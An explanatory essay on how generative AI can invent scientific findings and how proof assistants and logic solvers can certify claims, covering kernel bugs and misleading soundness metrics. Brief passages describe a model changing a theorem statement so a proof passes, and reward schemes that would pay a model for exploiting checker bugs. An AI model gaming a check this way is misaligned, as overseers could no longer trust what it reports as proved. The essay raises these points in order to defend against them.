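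*Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) describes an opinion article in the journal *Patterns* in which Thomas Burger, a computational biologist at Grenoble Alpes University, examines ten possible uses of generative AI in biology. For Burger, the risk depends on whether the output is an idea that somebody will test or data that will serve as evidence. Choosing drugs for laboratory testing is one of the safer uses. An error may waste money or exclude a good drug, but an ineffective drug will still fail in the laboratory.

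Using AI-generated data in place of measurements is riskier. Researchers may want such synthetic data to fill gaps, protect patients' privacy, create comparison groups or use fewer animals. Suppose a team measures a protein in 20 treated and 20 untreated patients and finds a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment has no effect, is about 0.21, so this is weak evidence. A generative model then learns from these patients and adds 80 synthetic ones to each group, with the same averages and spread. The difference is still 0.4 standard deviations, but a standard test that treats all 200 patients as real gives a p-value of about 0.005. The team seems to have strong evidence for an effect, although it has not measured anything new.

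Each synthetic patient in this example could look entirely realistic, so inspecting them one by one would not expose the error, which is counting them as independent observations. A different model could instead distort the data so much that a real effect disappears.

Burger told Öz that the usual problem is harder to notice than an invented finding. Biologists run raw signals through many steps of computation before interpreting them, and a generative model at one step may strengthen or weaken a signal without anybody noticing. Burger's article bases this warning on how the methods work and does not measure how many false effects have been published.

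A related problem has appeared in brain research, where some scientists use a diffusion model to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at from a recording of brain activity. *Phantom Evidence* explains that the model has already learned what pictures normally look like. Combined with a program that sorts the brain data into familiar categories, it can produce a photorealistic image even when the brain data contribute almost nothing. A simple control is to give the system recordings that don't match the pictures. If the images look just as realistic, their realism is not evidence that the system has read anything from the brain.

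### What a remedy has to do

Some remedies make errors predictable enough to account for. SEEDS does this by using hundreds of forecasts instead of relying on one, and testing the resulting probabilities. This works for questions about averages and frequencies, but not for a single premise on which a whole argument depends. For a single output, it is more useful to flag likely errors, as AlphaFold 3 does with a confidence score that its developers have tested against experiments. No comparable score exists for the general claims of a language model.

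The remaining possibility is to let the model make mistakes but ensure that none of those mistakes can receive a certificate. The user would accept a statement only if it passed a check that ignores how convincing it sounds, and would treat everything else as unsupported. Such a system will reject some true statements, which is acceptable in science if researchers can investigate them in another way. For empirical claims, the check must also cover where the data came from. A test of the arithmetic in the synthetic-patient study would find no mistake, because the error is the claim that 200 people took part. Mathematics has no measurements to trace, so checking the proof is much closer to sufficient.

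## What does a proof checker guarantee?

A written proof contains everything needed to check it, so a developer can place a proof assistant between a language model and its users. The system then works as a loop:

1. People fix the statement in a formal language.
2. The model writes a proof of it.
3. The proof assistant tests the proof, and its kernel accepts or rejects the result.
4. After a rejection, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again.
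5. The system releases a proof only if the kernel has accepted it. If time runs out first, the system abstains.

Errors build up in a long proof as they do in a long answer. If a proof has 100 independent steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the proof is right only about 37% of the time. With a checker, the same model needs an average of 2.7 attempts to produce a valid proof, and it will fail ten times in a row only about 1% of the time. If the checker identifies the faulty step and the model rewrites only that step, it has to write an average of about 101 steps instead of about 273.

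A much worse model might produce a valid proof only once in a thousand attempts. It would take far longer and abstain more often, but as long as the checker works, any proof that passed would be just as valid as one from a better model.

### A proof that passes and one that fails

Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a : Nat, m = 2 * a)
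    (hn : ∃ b : Nat, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : Nat, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The premises `hm` and `hn` state that m and n are each twice some whole number, and the conclusion is that m + n is too. The two `obtain` lines name those numbers a and b. The last line proposes a + b as the number c, which leaves the equation 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) to prove. `omega`, a program that comes with Lean for this kind of arithmetic, finds a proof. The kernel checks that proof as well, so a mistake in `omega` could not make a false theorem pass.

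Now suppose a model claims that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, and copies the method:

```
theorem odd_add_odd (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a : Nat, m = 2 * a + 1)
    (hn : ∃ b : Nat, n = 2 * b + 1) :
    ∃ c : Nat, m + n = 2 * c + 1 := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩   -- error here
```

The `obtain` lines pass, but the last line fails because `omega` cannot prove that the sum, 2a + 2b + 2, equals the proposed form, 2a + 2b + 1. If the model tries a + b + 1 instead, the proposed form becomes 2a + 2b + 3, which is also wrong, and no other choice of c will work.

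The proof checker's error message shows only that this proof fails. To show that the claim is false, someone has to prove its negation, for example by deriving it from 1 + 1 = 2.

The model could also remove the error by changing the claim. If it deletes the final `+ 1` from the conclusion and uses `a + b + 1` as `c`, Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem now states that the sum of two odd numbers is *even*. The loop must therefore prevent the model from editing the statement.

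### What users still have to trust

An accepted proof is only as good as the parts of the system that the kernel cannot check, and the kernel itself.

| Part | What could go wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A programming mistake lets an invalid proof through | Run other kernels on the same proof |
| Axioms | The author adds a false or contradictory assumption | List the axioms the theorem depends on |
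| Placeholders | The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof | Look for it in the same list |
| Definitions | A familiar name refers to the wrong thing | Read the definitions |
| Theorem statement | The formal statement differs from the intended one | Read it, or compare it with a trusted version |

Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians choose an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets them treat related objects as the same. Anyone can add more axioms, including false ones such as 2 + 2 = 5. The placeholder `sorry` stands in for an unfinished proof and lets the rest of the file compile with a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem, including `sorry` if the proof relies on it.

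*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous author Sonny, uses seven short files to show how little a successful build guarantees on its own. All seven compile, but only one is free of tricks. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another that 1 is a prime number. The list of axioms exposes two of the six tricks. A third skips the kernel during the build, so it is found only by running the finished proof through a kernel again. The other three misuse definitions or types. They pass every automated check, including one by a separately written kernel, and a person can find them only by reading the statement and its definitions.

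Honest authors can also get a statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem might be translated into Lean as the statement that no natural numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. This looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and has no valid proof. This kind of mistake only wastes time. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the checker may accept a proof of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not match the written one, a translation problem that no kernel can detect.

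### Bugs in the checker

A rare flaw in a kernel mattered less when people wrote all the proofs, since they were unlikely to exploit it by accident. A model that keeps generating proofs until one passes can make a great many attempts. Suppose a flawed kernel accepts one invalid proof in a million. If the model makes a million independent attempts to prove a false statement, there is a 63% chance that the kernel will accept at least one, and any proof the system releases will be wrong.

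In July 2026, proof checkers accepted a false proof. According to the Collatz conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a checker written separately by another programmer, accepted it.

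Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean users can define new types of data, such as trees whose branches form a list. For some of these nested definitions, the kernel skipped a check on part of the definition. A user could put something meaningless there and make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. Lean's front end would have caught the problem, but the definition in the disproof went directly to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour.

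The nanoda checker did make the missing check, but an older version had an unrelated bug, which its developer had already fixed. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Multiplying the failure rates of two checkers as if they were independent would be a mistake, because a search can find a proof that gets past both.

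Lawrence Paulson, one of the developers of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in security to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught every one that the system found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that anyone believed, but they show that a second checker can help.

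Paulson mainly recommends putting less in the kernel. Lean and Rocq, another proof assistant, build features such as recursive data types into their kernels, and both have had bugs there. Systems like HOL Light derive the same features from a few basic rules, so a mistake in the derivation cannot lead to a contradiction. Isabelle also works this way, and it has had bugs too, though Paulson considers them few.

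The software around a kernel can fail too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a version of Lean displaying check marks beside a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem. The "proof" exploited a bug in the function that extracts parts of a text, not a flaw in the kernel's logic, and Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. One protection against such tricks is to export the proof as plain data and check it in a separate program, where none of the author's code can run.

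Lean's developers have also started to prove that the checkers are correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean and a command that runs them all. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and proved it consistent under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, some structure in set theory satisfies all of them. No structure could satisfy `False`, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it as long as the program runs as written.

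That last condition depends on the compiler, which turns the program into instructions for the computer. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and used a verification tool to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler mistake would now go unnoticed only if it affected both languages in the same way. Some circularity remains because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent.

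Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that no AI agent he has seen has tried to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. That is reassuring about the proofs published so far, but developers still have reason to fix the bugs, because rewarding a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for finding them.

### From competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Early systems used the loop on competition problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from whether Lean accepted its attempted proofs, and helped earn a silver-medal score on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to a timeline from Lean's developers, *Nature* published the work in November 2025, a month after the startup Harmonic released Aristotle, a mathematical system that also uses Lean.

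Since then, formal proofs can be much longer and written much faster. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard writes in the Xena post that his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

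Fermat's Last Theorem already had a proof that experts had accepted. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, had none until 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released one that he had found with Claude. It came as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, so nobody could have judged it by reading it through. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They had checked four things:

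1. **The statement.** It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it there.
2. **The build.** Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same exported proof.
3. **The match.** Volunteers put the Mathlib statement in a separate file, without any of Alpöge's code. Two programs confirmed that his theorem was exactly the same.
4. **The proof.** Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the exported proof.

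The third check guards against the tricks with definitions described above, because nothing in the 175,187 files could change the meaning of the separate statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had also described that statement more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, describes his separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the checker nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, over 200 times shorter, with identical theorem statements. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all accepted it. The shorter version is easier to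 study, but it gives users of the theorem no new guarantee beyond another round of checks.

### The errors in a 15,000-page proof

A checker can also test published proofs. In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. A theorem known as the classification sorts them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

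In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean version, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives its length as 43.1 million lines. Most of the problems found in the published work were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But in 34 places the Lean proof had to depart notably from the published record.

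The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, it came from a 1986 argument by John Walter, which relied on the constructions in the proof never leading outside a certain family of groups. The group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements, is a counterexample. Axiom's team and the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon filled the gap using a new theorem that builds on Solomon's work from 1976. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true, although the proof was wrong.

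For forty years, then, the classification had depended on an invalid argument for a true theorem. Experts had good reasons to believe the theorem anyway. But Lean requires someone to fill in every detail of a proof, which no reader of Walter's argument had to do.

The definitions are still a weak point in the formal version. The Xena post estimates that about 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the groups on the list, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof the best evidence that they are right, and this reasoning is sound for one kind of mistake. If the definition of a sporadic group described something else, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. A definition that is too broad is harder to rule out this way, because extra entries make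 it easier to prove that every simple group is on the list.

### Proofs about software

The same method works for computer programs, because a program's behaviour follows from its code by exact rules. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Programmers normally test these libraries by fuzzing, which means running them on many varied inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and proved that no input up to a certain size could make the tests fail.

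Even for inputs of only 20 bytes, a proof covers about 10⁴⁸ possibilities, far more than any computer could try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs for Rocq contain about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug, in the widely used XML-reading library libexpat, made the program write past the end of its allotted memory on certain inputs.

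According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these guarantees cover only 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes. The proofs do not cover code that none of those test programs call, or programs that run several threads at once. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and running in a mathematical model of the chip and the Linux operating system. Most laptops and phones use other processors, so they run differently compiled versions that the proofs do not cover. A chip with a design fault might also behave differently from the model.

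The proofs also show only that a test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, not that its output is correct. An image library that turned every photograph into a blank square could meet this specification. Claude did prove a stronger result, that zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, follows the published standard for its format. Such a proof takes more work because somebody has to write down what the correct output is.

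### What the incompleteness theorems imply

Checking a finished proof takes no insight, but it can take a lot of computing. The kernel may need long calculations to confirm that two expressions are equal. Some Lean projects now exceed 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current method for running external kernels cannot handle projects of that size. If a kernel runs out of time or memory, it has not accepted the proof, so the system abstains.

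Finding a proof is a different problem from checking one. A program could list every possible proof in order of length and check each one. If the statement has a proof, the program will eventually find it, though the search may take too long to be practical. If it has none, the program may run forever. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can determine in every case whether a statement has a proof. A real system therefore needs a time limit, and if the search reaches that limit, the user cannot tell whether the statement is false, unprovable or just difficult to prove. Searching for a proof of the negation as well helps, because finding either proof settles the question.

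Under Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation. One example is the continuum hypothesis, that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither refute nor prove it. A system that relied on those axioms would never find a proof of the hypothesis or of its negation, so it would have to abstain, but it would not accept a falsehood.

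Gödel's second incompleteness theorem affects the guarantee more directly, because it shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The proof behind con-leche therefore has to assume that a version of set theory is consistent. Hales describes this version as the standard axioms plus some assumptions about very large infinite sets. If those axioms contradicted each other, every statement would have a proof, and even a bug-free kernel would accept false statements. Mathematicians have used the standard axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is strong evidence that they are consistent but not a proof.

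## Can logic check claims made in ordinary language?

In mathematics, people can write a statement in a formal language before a model tries to prove it. Scientific papers and chatbot answers are in ordinary prose, so somebody has to translate them first. Most systems that check prose use a language model for the translation and a solver for the logic:

1. The language model translates the premises and the claim into formulas.
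2. The solver tests whether the premises and the claim can all be true together. If they can't, the claim contradicts the premises.
3. The solver tests whether the premises and the denial of the claim can all be true together. If they can't, the claim follows from the premises.
4. If both combinations are possible, the premises leave the claim undecided.
5. The system shows the result to the user or returns it to the language model, which revises its answer.

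As with a Lean proof, the result is only as good as the translation, which here is the work of a language model.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Every sample heated above 60 °C denatured. Sample 7 reached 72 °C, so sample 7 denatured." (A protein denatures when it loses its folded shape.) In the input language of Z3, a widely used SMT solver, the third step looks like this:

```
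(declare-sort Sample 0)
(declare-fun temp (Sample) Real)
(declare-fun denatured (Sample) Bool)
(declare-const s7 Sample)
(assert (forall ((x Sample)) (=> (> (temp x) 60) (denatured x))))
(assert (= (temp s7) 72))
(assert (not (denatured s7)))
(check-sat)
```

The first two `assert` lines contain the premises, and the third denies the conclusion. Z3 returns `unsat`, meaning that the three cannot all be true, so the system accepts the claim.

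The chatbot then adds, "Sample 8 stayed at 45 °C, so it did not denature." This time Z3 returns `sat`, along with a counterexample in which sample 8 is at 45 °C and has denatured. The rule covers only samples heated above 60 °C, and acid, for example, can denature a protein at a lower temperature. Sample 8 may be intact, but the system rejects the inference because the premises don't establish whether it denatured.

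The argument about sample 7 can fail the same way as the earlier one about penicillin. Laboratories copy DNA at about 72 °C using Taq polymerase, an enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium. If this enzyme were in the sample, it would not have denatured, and the first premise would be false. The formulas would be the same, so the system would still accept the claim.

Some counterexamples are much harder to spot. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, illustrates the service with the example of a senior who has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot answers that this is not enough, and the usual senior price is $35.75 with fees and tax. But visitors can buy credits for 60 cents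 each, and each credit counts as a dollar towards admission. The solver found that 15 credits bring the total down to about $35.34, even though using them reduces the senior discount. The language models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

### Errors in translation

*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) credits two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, with helping to establish the combination of language model and solver, in which the model translates a problem into logical formulas and the solver reasons over them. Logic-LM returned the solver's error messages to the model so that it could repair its formulas. LINC had the model translate each problem several times and took a majority vote on the results. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) still used the same two steps, with Z3 as the solver.

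These early systems worked on short logic puzzles but could fail badly on real documents. Li and colleagues tested them on ContractNLI, a set of questions about contracts, using newer language models from the Seed and DeepSeek families. Logic-LM got 0% of the questions right with either model, while LINC got 16% right with Seed and 0.2% with DeepSeek. Random guessing would score higher, so the systems must usually have failed to produce a usable answer.

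One protection is to translate a sentence several times and use the solver to test whether the formulas are equivalent. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) generates three translations of each claim and requires at least two to agree. Amazon's service uses three models and by default requires all three to agree. Comparing translations catches random mistakes, but not a misreading that the translations share. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, 252 answers about contracts were wrong even though DeepSeek had read each contract twice with the same result. A further check against the contract's text removed 63 of these wrong answers, but also 51 correct ones.

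A more independent test compares the model's formula with one that does not come from a language model. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a large hand-written grammar of English to derive the possible meanings of each sentence. "Every student read a book" has two meanings, since the students may have read the same book or different ones. FOL-Proof accepts the model's formula if the solver shows it is equivalent to one of the derived meanings. It rejects the formula only if the search was complete and found no match, and otherwise it abstains.

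Clark and Katz also measured how often three small language models translated correctly. On simple benchmark sentences, 66–74% of the formulas had the right meaning. On longer sentences they designed to be difficult, only 23% did, and 1,288 of the 3,000 formulas were not well formed. Larger models are better at producing well-formed output. Singh and colleagues found that a model with 20 billion parameters wrote valid solver code only about 30% of the time, while larger models did so more than 90% of the time.

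To test how much the grammar check helps, Clark and Katz used it on three sets of logic problems. Without the check, a reasoning program used the first translation that would run, while with it, the program answered only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise.

| Problem set | Answered, unchecked | Correct | Answered, checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 90% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
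| RuleTaker | 96% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 52% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

A single uncertified premise blocks a whole problem, which explains the low figure for ProofWriter. The perfect accuracy is impressive, but the sentences in these sets follow a limited number of patterns, and the researchers wrote separate interpretation rules for each one. FOL-Proof covers only a controlled fragment of English, and most scientific prose is much more varied.

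Even within that fragment, grammar allows some meanings that few people would intend. FOL-Proof accepted a formula meaning "no A is P" as a translation of sentences of the form "Some A is not P". Given "Some samples are not contaminated", the solver would then treat every sample as clean.

### Premises that the model adds

Most arguments in prose leave some premises unstated. If a text gives Charlie's year of birth as 2005 and concludes that he is at most 18 in 2023, it relies on an unstated rule connecting age with year of birth. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir et al., 2025) checks a language model's reasoning one step at a time. When a step does not follow from the earlier ones, a language model looks for a missing premise in the source document or in common sense, and the solver tests whether the step follows once that premise is added. The user gets a list of the argument's assumptions.

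This makes hidden assumptions easier to inspect, but a model that has made a wrong step may also supply a false premise to support it. Feng and colleagues tested the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They report how many chains of reasoning passed and how many of those led to the right answer. From these figures we can work out the accuracy of the rest:

| Questions | Passed | Correct if passed | Correct if not passed |
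|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial logic problems (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| US tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| Biomedical research (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

Passing the check is strong evidence of a right answer in the artificial problems, where all the premises are given. In the biomedical questions, which come with abstracts of research papers, passing makes a difference of only about four percentage points in how often the answer is right. Another language model judged that about one in eight of the premises supposedly taken from those abstracts was unsupported by them.

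Feng and colleagues also had the model revise reasoning that failed. For the biomedical questions, the share of reasoning that passed rose from 25.3% to 33.4%, but the share of right answers only from 81.4% to 82.0%. When the model also received a second model's verdict on its premises, 36.9% passed and only 80.5% of the answers were right. The feedback seems to have done more to help the model write reasoning that passes than to help it find the right answer.

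In CPUNeSy, the system by Li and colleagues, the model can supply only basic facts from the source, and only the solver can derive conclusions from them. In the protein example, the model could supply the fact that sample 7 reached 72 °C but not the conclusion that the sample denatured. The system answers only if two separate readings of the source agree, and on some tasks it also has a model check the facts against the source again.

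One test used 1,100 medical calculations based on patients' notes. With DeepSeek, CPUNeSy answered 66.6% of the questions and got 95.2% of those right. DeepSeek with reference material but no solver answered 85.5% of all the questions correctly. When the researchers used this second setup for the questions CPUNeSy had left unanswered, overall accuracy rose to 90.4%. A hospital would need to mark those extra answers clearly as uncertified.

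Li and colleagues also measured the solver's benefit separately from that of the extra checks. On 240 legal questions that required several steps, the best method without a solver got 87.9% right. A solver with a single reading of the source and no certificate got 98.8%, and the full system got 97.1%. The solver accounted for nearly all the improvement on these questions. The other checks are mainly useful for deciding which answers to withhold.

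### What "99% soundness" measures

An and colleagues report that Amazon's service exceeds "99% soundness". This is not the share of its verdicts that are right. They define soundness as:

```
soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)
```

The researchers tested the service three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, which gave 1,689 decisions. About two-thirds of the answers were valid. They had made most of the others by altering valid answers, for example by removing a condition.

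| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give a soundness of 99.4%. But the service approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. It approved 14.9% of the valid answers, and its overall accuracy was 42.4%. A service that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. LINC had a soundness of 99.9% in the same test because it approved only 76 answers and produced no verdict in 696 cases.

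An and colleagues defend the measure by pointing out that a company with thousands of daily conversations wants to know how likely any one of them is to end in a wrong approval. Answers that fail can go back to the model for revision or on to a human employee. The measure is reasonable for the company, but a customer who sees an approved answer needs to know how often approvals are right, which depends on how often the chatbot's answers are valid. If the service's error rates stayed the same, 99.4% of approvals would be right for a chatbot whose answers were valid 95% of the time, but only about half would be right if 10% of its answers were valid.

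The researchers also compared the service with three language-model judges that approved an answer only when they all agreed. The judges made 366 correct approvals and 30 wrong ones. Amazon's service is therefore the better choice only if a wrong approval does more harm than about ten missed correct ones, as it may well do for a bank or an insurer.

The researchers spent several hours reviewing and correcting the formulas translated from Ryanair's refund policy. On 62 test questions, this reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of valid answers that the service approved from 25% to 45.5%. They had used some of these questions during the review, so the improvement on new questions might be smaller.

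### True conclusions that mislead

A claim can follow from true premises and still give readers a false impression. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, describe several ways this can happen. In one example, a fact-checker's only evidence is that tariffs for France will go up by 10%, and it has to check the claim that tariffs will go up by 10% for either France or some other European countries. In logic, "A or B" follows from A, whatever B is, so the claim passes a logical check. But most readers will infer that tariffs might go up for other countries, which the evidence doesn't support.

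The same thing could happen in a medical summary. If a trial showed that a drug lowers blood pressure but did not measure cholesterol, the sentence "The drug lowers blood pressure or cholesterol" would be true. But it would suggest to many readers that the drug might lower cholesterol.

Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called claim expansion. A language model lists the inferences that people would probably draw from a claim, and the solver tests whether each one follows from the premises. The claim's score is the share that do. The claim about tariffs would lose points because the premises don't support the inference about other countries.

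The method's weakness is that a language model writes the list of inferences on which the score depends. The model may overlook the misleading inference, which leaves the claim with a high score, or invent inferences that no reader would draw, which gives an honest claim a low one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models may hallucinate inferences or add social biases, and suggest discounting inferences for which the model reports low confidence, but this still relies on the model's judgement. They do not test the method, so nobody yet knows how often it would catch a misleading claim.

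They also reject showing readers the logical derivation, because many people would not read it or could not spot the problem. This is a good objection to long derivations, but in the tariff example it would be enough to print the one verified premise instead of the weaker claim. A checker could do something similar whenever a claim contains an "or" and the premises establish one of the alternatives.

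### Sentences that resist translation

Many scientific claims use terms with no exact boundary. To translate "This compound is highly toxic" into logic, someone has to choose a threshold, such as a lethal dose below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The solver can then check the claim, but the formula is more precise than the original sentence, and toxicologists might choose different thresholds. Rewriting rules in more explicit terms can help even without a solver. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a system for checking contracts against company rules, doing so raised a language model's accuracy in judging the contracts from 76.1% to 84.4%.

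To avoid forcing vague sentences into formulas, VERGE has a language model sort the claims in an answer. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to the solver, while vague, probabilistic and commonsense claims go to a panel of language-model judges. If a claim contradicts the premises, the solver finds a small set of conditions whose removal would resolve the conflict, and the model uses that set to revise the answer.

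Singh and colleagues tested VERGE with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The model got 14.2% right by itself and 30.5% with VERGE. The score fell to 15.2% when the researchers sent every claim to the solver, and to 13.2% when they used only the judges. On logic-grid puzzles, which contain few vague terms, the full system got 91.0% right, compared with 70.2% for the judges alone.

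Combining a solver with judges works well, but it weakens the meaning of "verified". VERGE accepts an answer if its claims are consistent with one another and its overall score is at least 0.75. A claim counts as 1 if the solver has proved it and 0.9 if the judges support it. An answer can therefore score 0.9 and pass even if the solver has proved none of it. Singh and colleagues themselves warn of "verified hallucinations", in which the solver proves a mistranslated claim.

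Rules with exceptions cause a different problem. In first-order logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, but scientists and lawyers often state a general rule and qualify it later. Ryanair's policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later allows refunds in some cases, such as denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both statements into strict rules. When a passenger who had been denied boarding asked for a refund, the service classified the situation as impossible. "Mammals give birth to live young" would cause the same problem in a text that also mentions the platypus, a mammal that lays eggs.

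Some researchers use other logics for such cases. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, compared four logics in the proof assistant Isabelle on 103 problems, many from medical ethics. In one, a patient confused by fever refuses a life-saving treatment, and the task is to explain why doctors should treat the patient anyway. The best results came from KD, a logic in which anything obligatory is also permitted. With it, GPT-4o, which could rewrite each explanation up to three times, produced one that Isabelle accepted in 80 of the 103 cases. First-order logic did worse overall but best on commonsense problems, so a system would have to choose a suitable logic for each text. An explanation that Isabelle accepts is a valid argument, but its premises may still be wrong.

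An "if–then" formula cannot fully express a causal claim. When a barometer falls, a storm often follows, but pushing the needle down by hand will not cause one. A solver can check "if the barometer falls, there will be a storm" against a set of premises, but the formula does not specify what would happen if somebody interfered with the barometer. Researchers can add formal rules about interventions, but they then need further premises, such as that no hidden factor affects both the supposed cause and its effect. A solver cannot establish whether those premises are true.

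Universal claims are hard for some systems too. VERGE's solver works with formulas that do not contain "every", because it can always decide those. VERGE sends claims that need a general rule, including most scientific laws, to the language-model judges instead.

Statistical claims are difficult for logic to check because valid reasoning preserves truth but not high probability. Doubts about the premises add up, so a valid proof from many fairly probable premises may give little support to its conclusion. A solver can still check the arithmetic in a statistical report, such as whether 18 recoveries among 24 patients is 75%. Whether we can expect about 75% of future patients to recover depends on how the researchers chose those 24.

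## Can empirical claims be given machine-checked proofs?

A solver can check a recovery rate only after someone has counted the recovered patients. Many premises in empirical science are measurements like this, and reasoning from a number cannot reveal that a nurse recorded it incorrectly or that a language model invented it.

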